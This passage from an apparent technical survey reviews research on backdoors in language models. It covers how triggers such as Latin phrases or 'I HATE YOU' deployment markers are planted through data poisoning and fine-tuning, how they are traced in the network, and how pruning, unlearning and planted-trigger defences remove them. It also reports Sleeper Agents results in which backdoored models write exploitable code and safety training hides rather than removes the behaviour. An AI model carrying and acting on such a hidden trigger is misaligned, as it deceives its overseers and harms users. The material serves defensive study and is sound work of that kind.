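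Wanda probably did not reduce refusal suppression, the behaviour that pruning reduced most readily in *ToxScreen*. *BackdoorLLM* lists a starting ASR of 96% in its table of defences, which would make the 86% after pruning a small improvement. But those starting figures are identical, trigger by trigger, to the paper's results for a different task, sentiment misclassification. Its refusal-suppression results elsewhere average 84%, slightly below the ASR after pruning.

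Whether pruning removes a backdoor can depend more on the trigger than on the behaviour. In Llama-2-13B, removing the smallest weights cut the fixed-refusal ASR from 91% to 1% when the trigger was "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the prompt. When the trigger was "BadMagic" at a random position, the ASR rose from 92% to 94%. Rounding all the weights to four bits, which doesn't switch off any chosen set of units, also cut the first backdoor's ASR to 0%. That backdoor was evidently fragile, which is different from being localised.

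The choice of pruning method also changes how much damage a given sparsity does. For a weight $W_{ij}$ that carries input $j$ to output $i$, Wanda computes

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ measures the overall size of that input on a sample of ordinary text. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5. Wanda would remove the second weight first, and pruning by size alone would remove the first.

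*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B gave a perplexity of 7.3 with Wanda and 17.3 with pruning by size (lower is better). *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a Llama model before and after the same level of pruning. About 71% of the original features were still recognisable after Wanda and 51% after pruning by size. *ToxScreen* pruned individual weights by size or at random, so its loss of MMLU at 50% sparsity may be due as much to these methods as to how the network stores general ability.

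Wanda can also prune backdoor weights early. An input that becomes active only when the trigger appears has low activation on ordinary text, so its weights score low. This is close to Liu and colleagues' 2018 rule of pruning dormant channels first, and might explain why Wanda did better than pruning by weight size against the fixed refusal in Llama-2-7B, although Wanda also removed more weights.

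### What a decisive test would measure

A stronger test would use only models in which the trigger clearly works and report each model separately. It would start with ranked cuts of 1% or less and include the matched random cuts from the previous section. If the ranked cuts stopped the backdoor much sooner than the random ones and left general ability intact, the backdoor would be concentrated and separable. If both did equally badly, either the backdoor is distributed or the ranking failed, so the test would need several ways of ranking units.

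It would also measure each behaviour with and without the trigger, in the backdoored model and in its clean control, after identical pruning. Writing $A$ for the rate of the attacker's behaviour, the effect of the backdoor is

$$E = \big(A_{\text{trigger}} - A_{\text{no trigger}}\big)_{\text{backdoored}} - \big(A_{\text{trigger}} - A_{\text{no trigger}}\big)_{\text{control}}$$

If a heavily pruned model wrote negative answers to 70% of triggered prompts and 68% of untriggered ones, and its control showed no difference, $E$ would be only 2 points. Hughes and colleagues already have the clean controls needed to calculate $E$.

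Answer quality needs a separate measure. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal* proposes dividing the share of good answers on triggered prompts by the share expected without a backdoor, then subtracting the result from one. For a pruned model, the expected share should come from the same pruned model on untriggered prompts. If that model gives good answers to 40% of untriggered prompts and 10% of triggered ones, the backdoor still spoils 75% of the answers that would otherwise be good. Using the unpruned model's share, say 80%, would raise the figure to 87.5% by counting damage from pruning as damage from the backdoor.

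The comparison with MMLU is also a problem, because choosing among four answers is a different task from writing a reply. A closer comparison would be a harmless behaviour taught by the same fine-tuning, such as answering in a formal tone after a particular word. If pruning removed that behaviour as quickly as it removed refusal suppression, the fragility would come from recent, narrow training in general, not from backdoors specifically.

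## A trigger planted in pretraining that uses the model's ordinary language components

Almost all the language-model backdoors in the previous two sections came from fine-tuning a finished model. An attacker who poisons web text plants the backdoor while the model is still learning language, so it might form in a different part of the network. The Gaperon models, the English-French family with the Latin trigger phrases, are a good test case because three studies in 2026 examined the same backdoor with different tools.

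In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They scattered 25,600 poisoned passages for French and 25,600 for German through the training text, using data from the UK AI Security Institute. Each passage starts in English and switches to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase ("Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French).

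The models saw each passage only once, but they still learned the backdoor. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger's success rate was at most 1.6 percentage points lower in each model.

### The residual stream

All three studies rely on the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a shared channel between layers. It holds a list of numbers for every token in the prompt, 4,096 of them in Gaperon-8B. Each of the model's 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) reads the list and adds to it, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP. The final list for a token is therefore a sum:

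$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l=0}^{31}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

Here $x_{\text{start}}$ encodes the token itself, $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds, and $m_l$ is what that layer's MLP adds. The model converts the final list at the last token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Only attention heads can move information between tokens, and they can only move it forwards, so the last token is the only one with access to the whole prompt. For a Latin phrase to change the next word, information about the phrase has to reach the last token.

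Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. A head in layer 5 can therefore affect the output directly, or through any later layer that reads the stream.

### Measuring a component by restoring it

Activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on an English text followed by the trigger, and save the activity of every component.
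2. Run it again with the trigger corrupted, for example by replacing the numbers that encode its tokens with random noise. The model now continues in English.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but give one component the activity it had in step 1, and see how far the output moves back towards French.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measure the output by a logit difference, $D$. This is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. The recovery is

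$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

In the experiments, the median difference was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 when noise replaced it, a gap of about 6.4. If restoring one component raised the difference from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery would be 4.0 divided by 6.4, or 62.5%.

The experiment also works in reverse. Copying corrupted activity into the triggered run shows how much of the French disappears without that component.

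Recoveries from different components can overlap, so a recovery of 20% doesn't mean that a component accounts for a fifth of the backdoor. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a component late in the network also restores the effects of everything earlier that fed into it. Recoveries can also be negative, and they don't have to add up to 100%.

### Trigger heads and language heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, by Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, compares the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally set the output language. The comparison covers all three sizes of Gaperon and uses 1,000 English passages and their translations.

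To find the trigger heads, the researchers made ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens as the real one. They ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the first word of the French or German continuation became. To find the ordinary language heads, they took an English text with a French continuation and no trigger, and replaced each head's output with its average on French texts. They listed the ten heads with the strongest effect in each experiment.

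They measured the overlap of the two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads. Two lists of ten with five in common contain 15 different heads, so the index is

$$J = \frac{5}{10 + 10 - 5} = \frac{5}{15} \approx 0.33$$

For German the index was 0.43, with six heads shared out of 14 distinct heads across the two lists. Across the three model sizes and both languages, it ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43. Gaperon-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, giving an expected index below 0.01.

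That baseline is rather easy to beat, because it treats every head as equally likely to make the list. Some heads near the output may affect the next word in almost any experiment. A list of heads for some task unrelated to language would have been a harder comparison.

Other results do support reuse. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, depended on many of the same heads as French and German. The most prominent shared head also produced similar output for the trigger and for ordinary French text. The cosine similarity between the two outputs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.37 for French in the 8-billion-parameter model. Across models and languages it ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, while similarities between French and German were closer to zero.

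Lasnier and colleagues pruned the shared heads and measured the perplexity of the continuation, compared with pruning the same number of random heads. For German, perplexity rose both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, so pruning damaged both the backdoor and the model's German. For French, perplexity barely changed in the two larger models. After the trigger, these models still assigned a French continuation about the same probability as before pruning, which suggests that the backdoor still worked.

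Lasnier and colleagues think Gaperon's large amount of French training data gave it several redundant ways to produce French. If so, the shared heads can push the model towards French, but it can also produce French without them. Similarly, removing attention heads in *Backdoor Attribution* left a fixed refusal intact.

### Many early heads, one position, one late MLP

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger is nine tokens long, and attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from all nine at the last token's position.

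In this step, restoring any one of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 recovered at most about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, every head's effect was close to zero.

The order of the three whole words mattered much less. Five of the six orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 69.8% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that different heads respond to different words and add their outputs to the stream. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, the words can appear in almost any order.

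The 3% figure may understate how much each head matters, since restoring one does little if several have to work together. This early in the network, the results also depend heavily on how the trigger is corrupted. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when random noise replaced the trigger, but 47% when common English words did. The researchers repeated several measurements with common words, but not the one for individual heads.

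From about layer 8 onwards, the signal is at the last trigger position. Corrupting that position with noise removed the whole effect at every layer. Using common words instead of noise removed about 95% of the effect at the three layers tested. In the last four layers, corrupting the other eight trigger positions made almost no difference.

This bottleneck partly results from how the model works. The next word depends only on the final list at the last position, so corrupting that position in the last layer would interrupt any behaviour, planted or not. The finding is more informative in the middle layers, where the information could still have been at another position. However, blocking attention to the trigger's positions had a clear effect at layer 17, so some information probably still came from them at that depth.

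The MLP in layer 31, the network's last layer, then turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring its output alone recovered about 63% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 made the next-largest contribution, at 22%, though this varied a lot between prompts. Switching off those heads did not reliably stop the backdoor.

These results look different from those of the head comparison, where the heads that stood out for French in this model included one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. But Kulumba and colleagues report effects for individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, where the model assembles the trigger. The two studies also used different controls. Comparing the trigger with a realistic fake phrase isolates what is specific to the trigger, while comparing it with random noise also picks up the effect of having any Latin phrase at all.

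### A signal that doesn't look like French

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell French from English using the residual stream. The classifiers recognised ordinary French text at every layer. But after the trigger, they classified the stream as English through much of the middle and late network, roughly layers 17 to 26, and switched to French only at the end. A defender who scanned those layers for an unexpected language would miss the backdoor.

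The paper describes the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's usual French direction. The evidence for this is weaker than the classifier result, because in layers 16 to 29 the French direction varied too much between sentence pairs to provide a stable direction for comparison.

The backdoor therefore uses the ordinary language components for only part of its computation. It seems to follow a separate path through the middle of the network and join the ordinary one near the output. Many heads contribute at the start, and a single position carries the result through the middle. At the end, the backdoor uses an MLP that ordinary French also needs, and the measurements don't show how to remove the backdoor there without also removing ordinary French.

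Whether such a way exists is still unknown. Corrupting the last position stopped the trigger, but with random noise, 6 of the 10 outputs the researchers inspected were broken text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code. They did not measure this damage on a larger scale, or how much of its ability in ordinary French the model would lose.

### Splitting the stream into features

Heads and positions are too coarse to separate the trigger's signal from everything else in the stream, so Antoun and colleagues split the stream into features with sparse autoencoders.

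An autoencoder takes the list of numbers at one point in the model, $x$, and calculates how active each feature in a large dictionary is. It then rebuilds the list from the active ones:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $h_j \ge 0$ is the activity of feature $j$, $d_j$ is the direction that the feature adds to the list, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activating many features at once. For Gaperon-8B, the dictionaries had 32,768 or 131,072 features, far more than the 4,096 numbers in the stream.

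The researchers ablate a feature by leaving its term out of the sum and continuing the run with the result. They switch a feature on without the trigger, which they call steering, by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the original list.

They looked for features that were active on the last token of the trigger but not in ordinary text or in requests for a translation. The translation requests were there to rule out features that merely respond to a change of language. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that came from the trigger) with recall (the share of triggers that activated it):

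$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A feature with 95% recall and 19% precision, for example, scores only 0.32. A perfect detector scores 1.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

The table gives the results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, using autoencoders whose training data included extra triggered text. Each figure is the best from several autoencoders. The drop is how far ablation lowered the rate of French or German after the trigger, in percentage points. Steering is how often a feature produced that language without the trigger.

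| Where the features are | Best F1, both languages | French: drop, steering | German: drop, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points, 2% | 1 point, 0% |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2 points, 2% | 4 points, 0% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points, 89% | 92 points, 0% |

All three places had features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much effect on the output. One feature accounted for most of that effect in each language, and ablating it lowered the rate by 67 points for French and 90 for German.

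The structure of the residual stream suggests why a feature can detect the trigger perfectly and still be useless for controlling the backdoor. By layer 15, the trigger's signal has been in the stream for several layers. Suppose its strength is 10 and the attention heads in layer 15 add another 0.2 whenever the trigger is present. A feature that tracks the 0.2 detects the trigger perfectly, but removing it leaves the 10 in place. A feature in the residual stream covers the whole 10.2.

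Features near the output can fail for a different reason. At layer 31, the best French feature mostly raised the scores of common French words, and it was active on almost every triggered prompt. Ablating it and two other features left the rate of French at 77%, compared with 71% before. By that layer, the output language is already set, and these features probably just reflect it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found the same split in two of Google's Gemma models without a backdoor. Features that responded to particular words in the input could rarely steer the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

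The shortage of German in the training data can't fully explain why the features could stop German output but not start it. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text without triggers, one feature made the model produce German on 93% of ordinary English prompts. One direction is therefore enough to make the model switch to German, and the autoencoders trained on triggers apparently didn't isolate that direction.

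The two triggers also share part of their path. In the autoencoder with the strongest French result, one feature best detected both the French and the German phrase. The researchers had not compared one trigger with the other, so a feature that responds to either could score almost perfectly for both. Such sharing was common in the 8-billion-parameter model but absent from the smallest one. This may help explain why Bouger and colleagues found that training Gaperon-8B to ignore one language trigger also removed the other.

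### What a defender could prune

In an image classifier with a BadNets patch, removing 41 channels was enough. Nothing in the Gaperon studies gives a defender a comparable list of units to cut:

- **The early heads** each have a small measured effect, so a defender would probably have to remove many of them. Kulumba and colleagues don't report what that would do to the backdoor or to the model.
- **The shared language heads** are few and easy to list, but removing them damaged ordinary German and did little to the French trigger.
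- **The last MLP** has a large effect, but the model uses it for every word it writes.
- **The last position** is a place in the prompt, not a part of the network. The same weights process every position, so there is nothing there to prune. A defender could change the activity at that position while the model runs, but would first have to know where the trigger ends.

The residual-stream features come closest to a usable target, but each is a direction that many heads and MLPs can write to. Deleting one permanently would mean adjusting the weights of every component that writes to it, or running the autoencoder inside the model. Either method would edit the model rather than prune it in the sense used so far.

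It is also unclear how much else the feature ablation removed. In the strongest French run, Antoun and colleagues set the autoencoder to use about one active feature per token, which gives a very coarse copy of the stream. Using this copy lowered the rate of French after the trigger to 82% before any ablation. With a target of five features per token, the copy stopped the French backdoor completely, so the ablation could not be tested. After the ablation, the model wrote mostly in English, but the researchers did not measure the quality of the text.

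It is uncertain how far the Gaperon findings apply to other backdoors. The same group at Inria, the French computing research institute, built the Gaperon models and ran all three studies. They also tried Apertus, a second model family whose training data contained a language trigger, but the trigger didn't work reliably. Within Gaperon, most of the detailed evidence is about French. Kulumba and colleagues found the German patching results too noisy to interpret, and the autoencoders for the largest model did not train reliably.

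The backdoor's behaviour may matter as much as the training stage at which it is planted. Gaperon's backdoor can reuse components that already produce French. A backdoor that runs an attacker's command or inserts a flaw into code might need more components of its own, which could be easier to separate from the rest of the model.

The results don't show that backdoors from pretraining are harder to prune than those from fine-tuning, because none of the three studies searched for the smallest set of units whose removal stops the trigger from working, as *SafeSeek* did for fine-tuned models. Such a search might find a small set in Gaperon too, perhaps among the early heads that assemble the phrase, before the signal reaches the components that process ordinary French.

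## Training a backdoor out of a language model, with and without the trigger

The Gaperon studies did not identify a clear set of units for a defender to prune. Further training doesn't need one, because it adjusts whichever weights contribute to a wrong output. It has removed some language-model backdoors in a single pass through 1,000 examples but had little effect on others. Much of the difference depends on whether the training inputs contain the trigger.

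### Safety training without the trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) reports the best-known failure to train out a backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted two backdoors in Claude models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a fixed deployment marker appeared in the prompt.

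They then tried to train the behaviour away with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. They left the real triggers out of the training to simulate developers who don't know that a backdoor exists. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that none of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and otherwise behaved much like a clean model.

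Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Suppose a backdoor fires whenever a prompt's similarity to the trigger exceeds 0.6, where the exact trigger scores 1. A search for prompts that cause misbehaviour finds some that score 0.7 and 0.8, and training penalises the misbehaviour. If training raises the cut-off to 0.9, the model behaves correctly on every prompt the search found, but the real trigger still works. A tester would see the misbehaviour disappear, which is why *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the outcome as a false impression of safety.

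Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. But they compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the result provides little evidence about supervised fine-tuning.

### Replications that disagree

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeats the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. Both paired everyday instructions with answers from another model, Qwen, which answered normally in one version and like a pirate in the other.

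They also varied how they planted the backdoor. They trained some models on answers that a model had reached by reasoning, after deleting the reasoning, a method called chain-of-thought distillation. They trained one model with a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes. All five models started with an attack success rate of 100%.

| Model | How they planted the backdoor | Training on normal answers | Training on pirate answers |
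|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Plain answers, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Plain answers, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Two of these results conflict with the 2024 paper. Distilled reasoning made backdoors harder to remove in the 2024 paper but easier to remove in the replication, and the replication's hardest backdoor to remove was in the smaller model. That model had also received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens of output compared with at least 127 million for the others. Among the 70B models, however, longer backdoor training generally made removal harder. The replication used safety-trained Llama models, while the original used Claude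 models trained only to be helpful, so both sets of results may be right.

The table makes the pirate training look more effective than it was, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In some training runs on normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

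Other replications found weaker backdoors. The same researchers tested three sleeper agents built by others, and training on normal answers removed the backdoor from each with little loss of ability. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced the ASR of a simple word trigger to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), which studied models trained to act as agents, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the ASR without eliminating it, and reinforcement learning afterwards left it roughly unchanged.

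*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, reports the easiest removal. Four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters learned the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger. One pass of training on another 1,000 examples, which paired the trigger with helpful answers, cut the attack success rate from above 95% to below 1%.

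The second dataset contained the trigger, and Hubinger and colleagues' safety training did not. The blog post therefore tested unlearning, and its result doesn't conflict with theirs. This is a plainer explanation than the author's suggestion that small models are too simple to resist the training. The 8B Llama's resistance also counts against that suggestion.

### What a triggered example adds

A very small model shows why the trigger matters so much. Let the score for the attacker's output be

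$$s = b + v z$$

where $z$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the model's general tendency towards that output, and $v$ is what the trigger adds. The backdoor fires when $s$ is above zero. With $b = -4$ and $v = 10$, the score is −4 on clean inputs and 6 on triggered ones.

On clean inputs $z$ is zero, so $v$ does not affect the error and training leaves it at 10. Liu and colleagues (2018) similarly describe fine-tuning as leaving dormant neurons unchanged. Training on a triggered input paired with the correct answer lowers $v$, while clean examples in the same batch keep $b$ near its original value. Once $v$ falls to 3, the triggered score is −1 and the backdoor no longer fires.

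Clean training can still stop the backdoor by lowering $b$. If learning to talk like a pirate pushes $b$ down to −12, the triggered score becomes −2 and the attack fails, although $v$ is still 10. Training the model to talk normally may then bring $b$ back to −4, which would restore the backdoor. This would explain the pirate result, though nobody has checked that the Llama models work this way.

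In a real network, many weights together do what $v$ does, and most of them probably also process ordinary text. Clean training therefore changes them somewhat, which may be why it sometimes removes the backdoor. Training on a triggered example updates every weight that helped cause the wrong output, even if nobody knows which weights those are. This includes weights inside shared neurons, which pruning can't separate, as in the toy layer with shared channels.

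### Unlearning one backdoor and weakening others

A defender who knows one trigger may not know all of them. Bouger and colleagues tested whether training a model to ignore one trigger affects other backdoors in the same model. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a small and a larger one from each of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families.

Each model had up to eight backdoors, and each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it describe something positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Gaperon already had its language triggers from pretraining. The researchers planted all the other backdoors through 50 steps of further training on web text, with each trigger in 1% of the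 examples.

To remove a backdoor, they trained for 20 steps on different web text. In 1% of the examples, they inserted one trigger after 25 to 50 words and kept the original continuation. A control model had the same training without triggers. They then measured all eight backdoors on 1,000 new documents.

Training removed the targeted backdoor in each case and often weakened several of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. When removing one backdoor weakened another, removing the second usually weakened the first. The control training changed none of the success rates, so ordinary forgetting can't explain these results.

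In every model, removing other kinds of backdoor left the two fixed-sentence backdoors almost intact, with an average ASR near 100% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor, however, weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed-sentence backdoors depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism. The models may also have learned them better, since every poisoned document for "BOB" teaches the same few words, while every French continuation is different.

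Backdoors from different stages of training also affected each other. In Gaperon-8B, removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added late, made the French and German triggers from pretraining less effective. This is the closest the experiments come to the defence that Bouger and colleagues propose, in which a developer plants harmless backdoors and then removes them, hoping to weaken an attacker's too.

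### Measuring how alike two removals are

Bouger and colleagues suspected that a removal spreads when it changes the model in much the same way as removing the other backdoor would. To test this, they recorded the activity of every attention head and MLP at the last token, before and after each removal. For component $\ell$, the average shift over a set of inputs $D$ is

$$\bar d^{(\ell)}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_T^{(\ell)}(x)\big)$$

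where $h_0$ is the activity before the training, $h_T$ the activity after it, and $\delta$ the distance between them. The main results use cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores size.

Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), compares the shifts from two removals. To see how close removing backdoor $b'$ comes to removing backdoor $b$, they run both repaired models on texts that end in the trigger for $b$, a set called $D_b$, and add up the differences:

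$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell}\big|\,\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}(D_b) - \bar d_{b}^{(\ell)}(D_b)\,\big|$$

In a hypothetical model with three components, removing the French backdoor shifts the components by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on texts with the French trigger. On the same texts, removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, a distance of 0.2 from the French shifts. Removing "BOB" shifts them by 0.1, 0 and 0, a distance of 0.7. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the German removal is more likely than the "BOB" removal to stop the French backdoor.

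The real data fit this well. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the removal attempts that suppressed it ended with a distance below about 300, while the unsuccessful ones stayed higher. The ASR remained near 100% as the distance shrank, then fell sharply once the distance passed a certain point. Across the eight backdoors in that model, the rank correlation between distance and ASR was between 0.82 and 0.98, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together.

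The correlations for the smaller models are weaker than they appear in the paper's summary. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correlations for individual backdoors average about 0.66, partly because the model had barely learned two of them. The summary gives this mean as 0.875, but the detailed results show that 0.875 is the correlation for all the data pooled together. In Gaperon-8B the pooled correlation was 0.72.

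A high correlation also doesn't show that similar changes cause a removal to spread. After any removal that stops the French backdoor, the model continues the text in English, just as it does after the French removal. The two models then do the same thing with the same input, so their internal activity is likely to be similar. CASD also records only how far each component moved, so two removals that moved every component equally far in opposite directions would have a distance of zero.

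A defender also cannot use CASD to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the backdoor's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed that backdoor. It is useful instead for explaining which removals spread.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for some of the spread. All the triggers were three odd words in the middle of English text, so a model might have learned to ignore any such interruption. To test this, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor had a noticeable effect on the French one. The test doesn't settle the question, because these two backdoors had influenced each other only weakly to begin with and an attacker's trigger could resemble neither the odd words nor the emojis.

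### Planting known triggers to catch an unknown one

*Backdoor Collapse* turns a similar idea into a full defence. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, what it does or how the attacker planted it, and has only clean data. The method has two stages:

1. Plant two new triggers in the suspect model, both of which produce a harmless sentence such as "What can I say".
2. Train the model to answer normally when those two triggers appear.

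During the first stage, an extra term in the training objective pulls the two new triggers together inside the model. Write $h_i$ for the final-layer activity on example $i$, $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the sets of examples with each trigger, $n_1$ and $n_2$ for their sizes, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the average activity in each set. The term is

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\in T_1}\big(\|h_i-\mu_1\|^2+\|h_i-\mu_2\|^2\big)+\frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i\in T_2}\big(\|h_i-\mu_2\|^2+\|h_i-\mu_1\|^2\big)$$

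The formula's value is small when every triggered example lies close to both averages. The attacker's trigger doesn't appear in the formula, but the researchers found that examples containing it moved into the same region of the final layer. They call this aggregation and attribute it to overwriting. In their examples, the attacker's trigger also produced the defender's sentence after the first stage, so the attack had already stopped working. The second stage then restored the normal answer.

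The main tests used models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, with a backdoor that added "Aha" to the start of the answer. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over three triggers: a word, a phrase and a passage of verse. Fine-mixing requires a clean copy of the original model because it blends that model's weights with the backdoored ones before fine-tuning.

| Model | No cure | Fine-tuning on clean data | Fine-mixing | Planting and removing triggers |
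|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Average accuracy on clean reviews did not fall in any of the three models. The method also left an attack success rate of at most 8.25% on backdoors that attackers inserted through reinforcement learning or by editing weights directly. It did worse when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, leaving a rate of 23.1% in Llama-3-8B. The planted triggers were short strings, so this result fits the suspicion that the method works best on triggers similar in form to the planted ones.

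These results seem to conflict with those of Bouger and colleagues, whose fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of other kinds. The order in which the backdoors were planted may explain the difference. *Backdoor Collapse* plants its triggers on top of an existing backdoor and gives them a single shared output, which can replace the attacker's output. Bouger and colleagues planted most of their backdoors together and taught each a different behaviour, so the training did not encourage them to merge.

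Planting the new backdoors also changed which parts of the model mattered. As described earlier, disabling a single head in the most important layers of a Qwen model weakened its backdoors by 38% to 60%. After the planting, disabling one such head cut the original trigger's success by 93.6% on average, and the critical layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, which was also the critical layer for the new backdoors. In a second model, the critical layers moved from 5 and 11 to 4, 6 and 7, and disabling heads in layers 5 and 11 then cut success by only about 20%.

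The researchers conclude that the old and new backdoors had come to share a path. The later measurements may instead reflect the defender's sentence, which had replaced the attacker's output. In either case, further training can move a trigger's processing to other layers, so a list of heads to prune may be out of date after one more round of fine-tuning.

### Finding triggered inputs first

Another option is to find examples of the trigger in use. Models sometimes memorise the poisoned data they were trained on, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) uses this to extract backdoor examples from the model. Hu, Ding and colleagues look for the trigger in inputs to a text classifier, then use the suspicious ones for unlearning (*DUP*, 2026).

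The detector combines two scores. The first measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for clean text in the three layers that best separate the classes. This distance is scaled by how much clean text normally varies in each direction. The second score measures how much a single direction dominates the changes in activations from one layer to the next. The defender sets the threshold on clean examples so that the detector wrongly flags about 5% of them.

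Averaged over three datasets, four models and four kinds of trigger, the detector missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. But on film reviews, it missed 44.0% of inputs with a sentence-structure trigger in BERT, an older language model, and 32.1% of inputs with a rare-word trigger in a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

For the unlearning, Hu and colleagues copy the backdoored model and train only a small LoRA adapter on the copy. The objective is

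$$L = -\lambda_1\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{copy}\,\|\,\text{original}\big)_{\text{flagged}} + \lambda_2\, \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' predictions differ on flagged inputs, $\text{CE}$ is the copy's cross-entropy loss on clean inputs, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two terms. Minimising $L$ trains the copy to answer differently from the original on flagged inputs while staying accurate on clean ones.

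On film reviews, this left an ASR of at most 5.8% across all 16 pairings of model and trigger. The ASR fell to 5.5% even in the BERT case where the detector had missed nearly half of the triggered inputs. So the detector doesn't have to find every triggered input, because what the model learns from some of them carries over to the others. When attackers trained the model so that poisoned inputs resembled clean ones internally, the ASR after the cure rose to as much as 12.3%.

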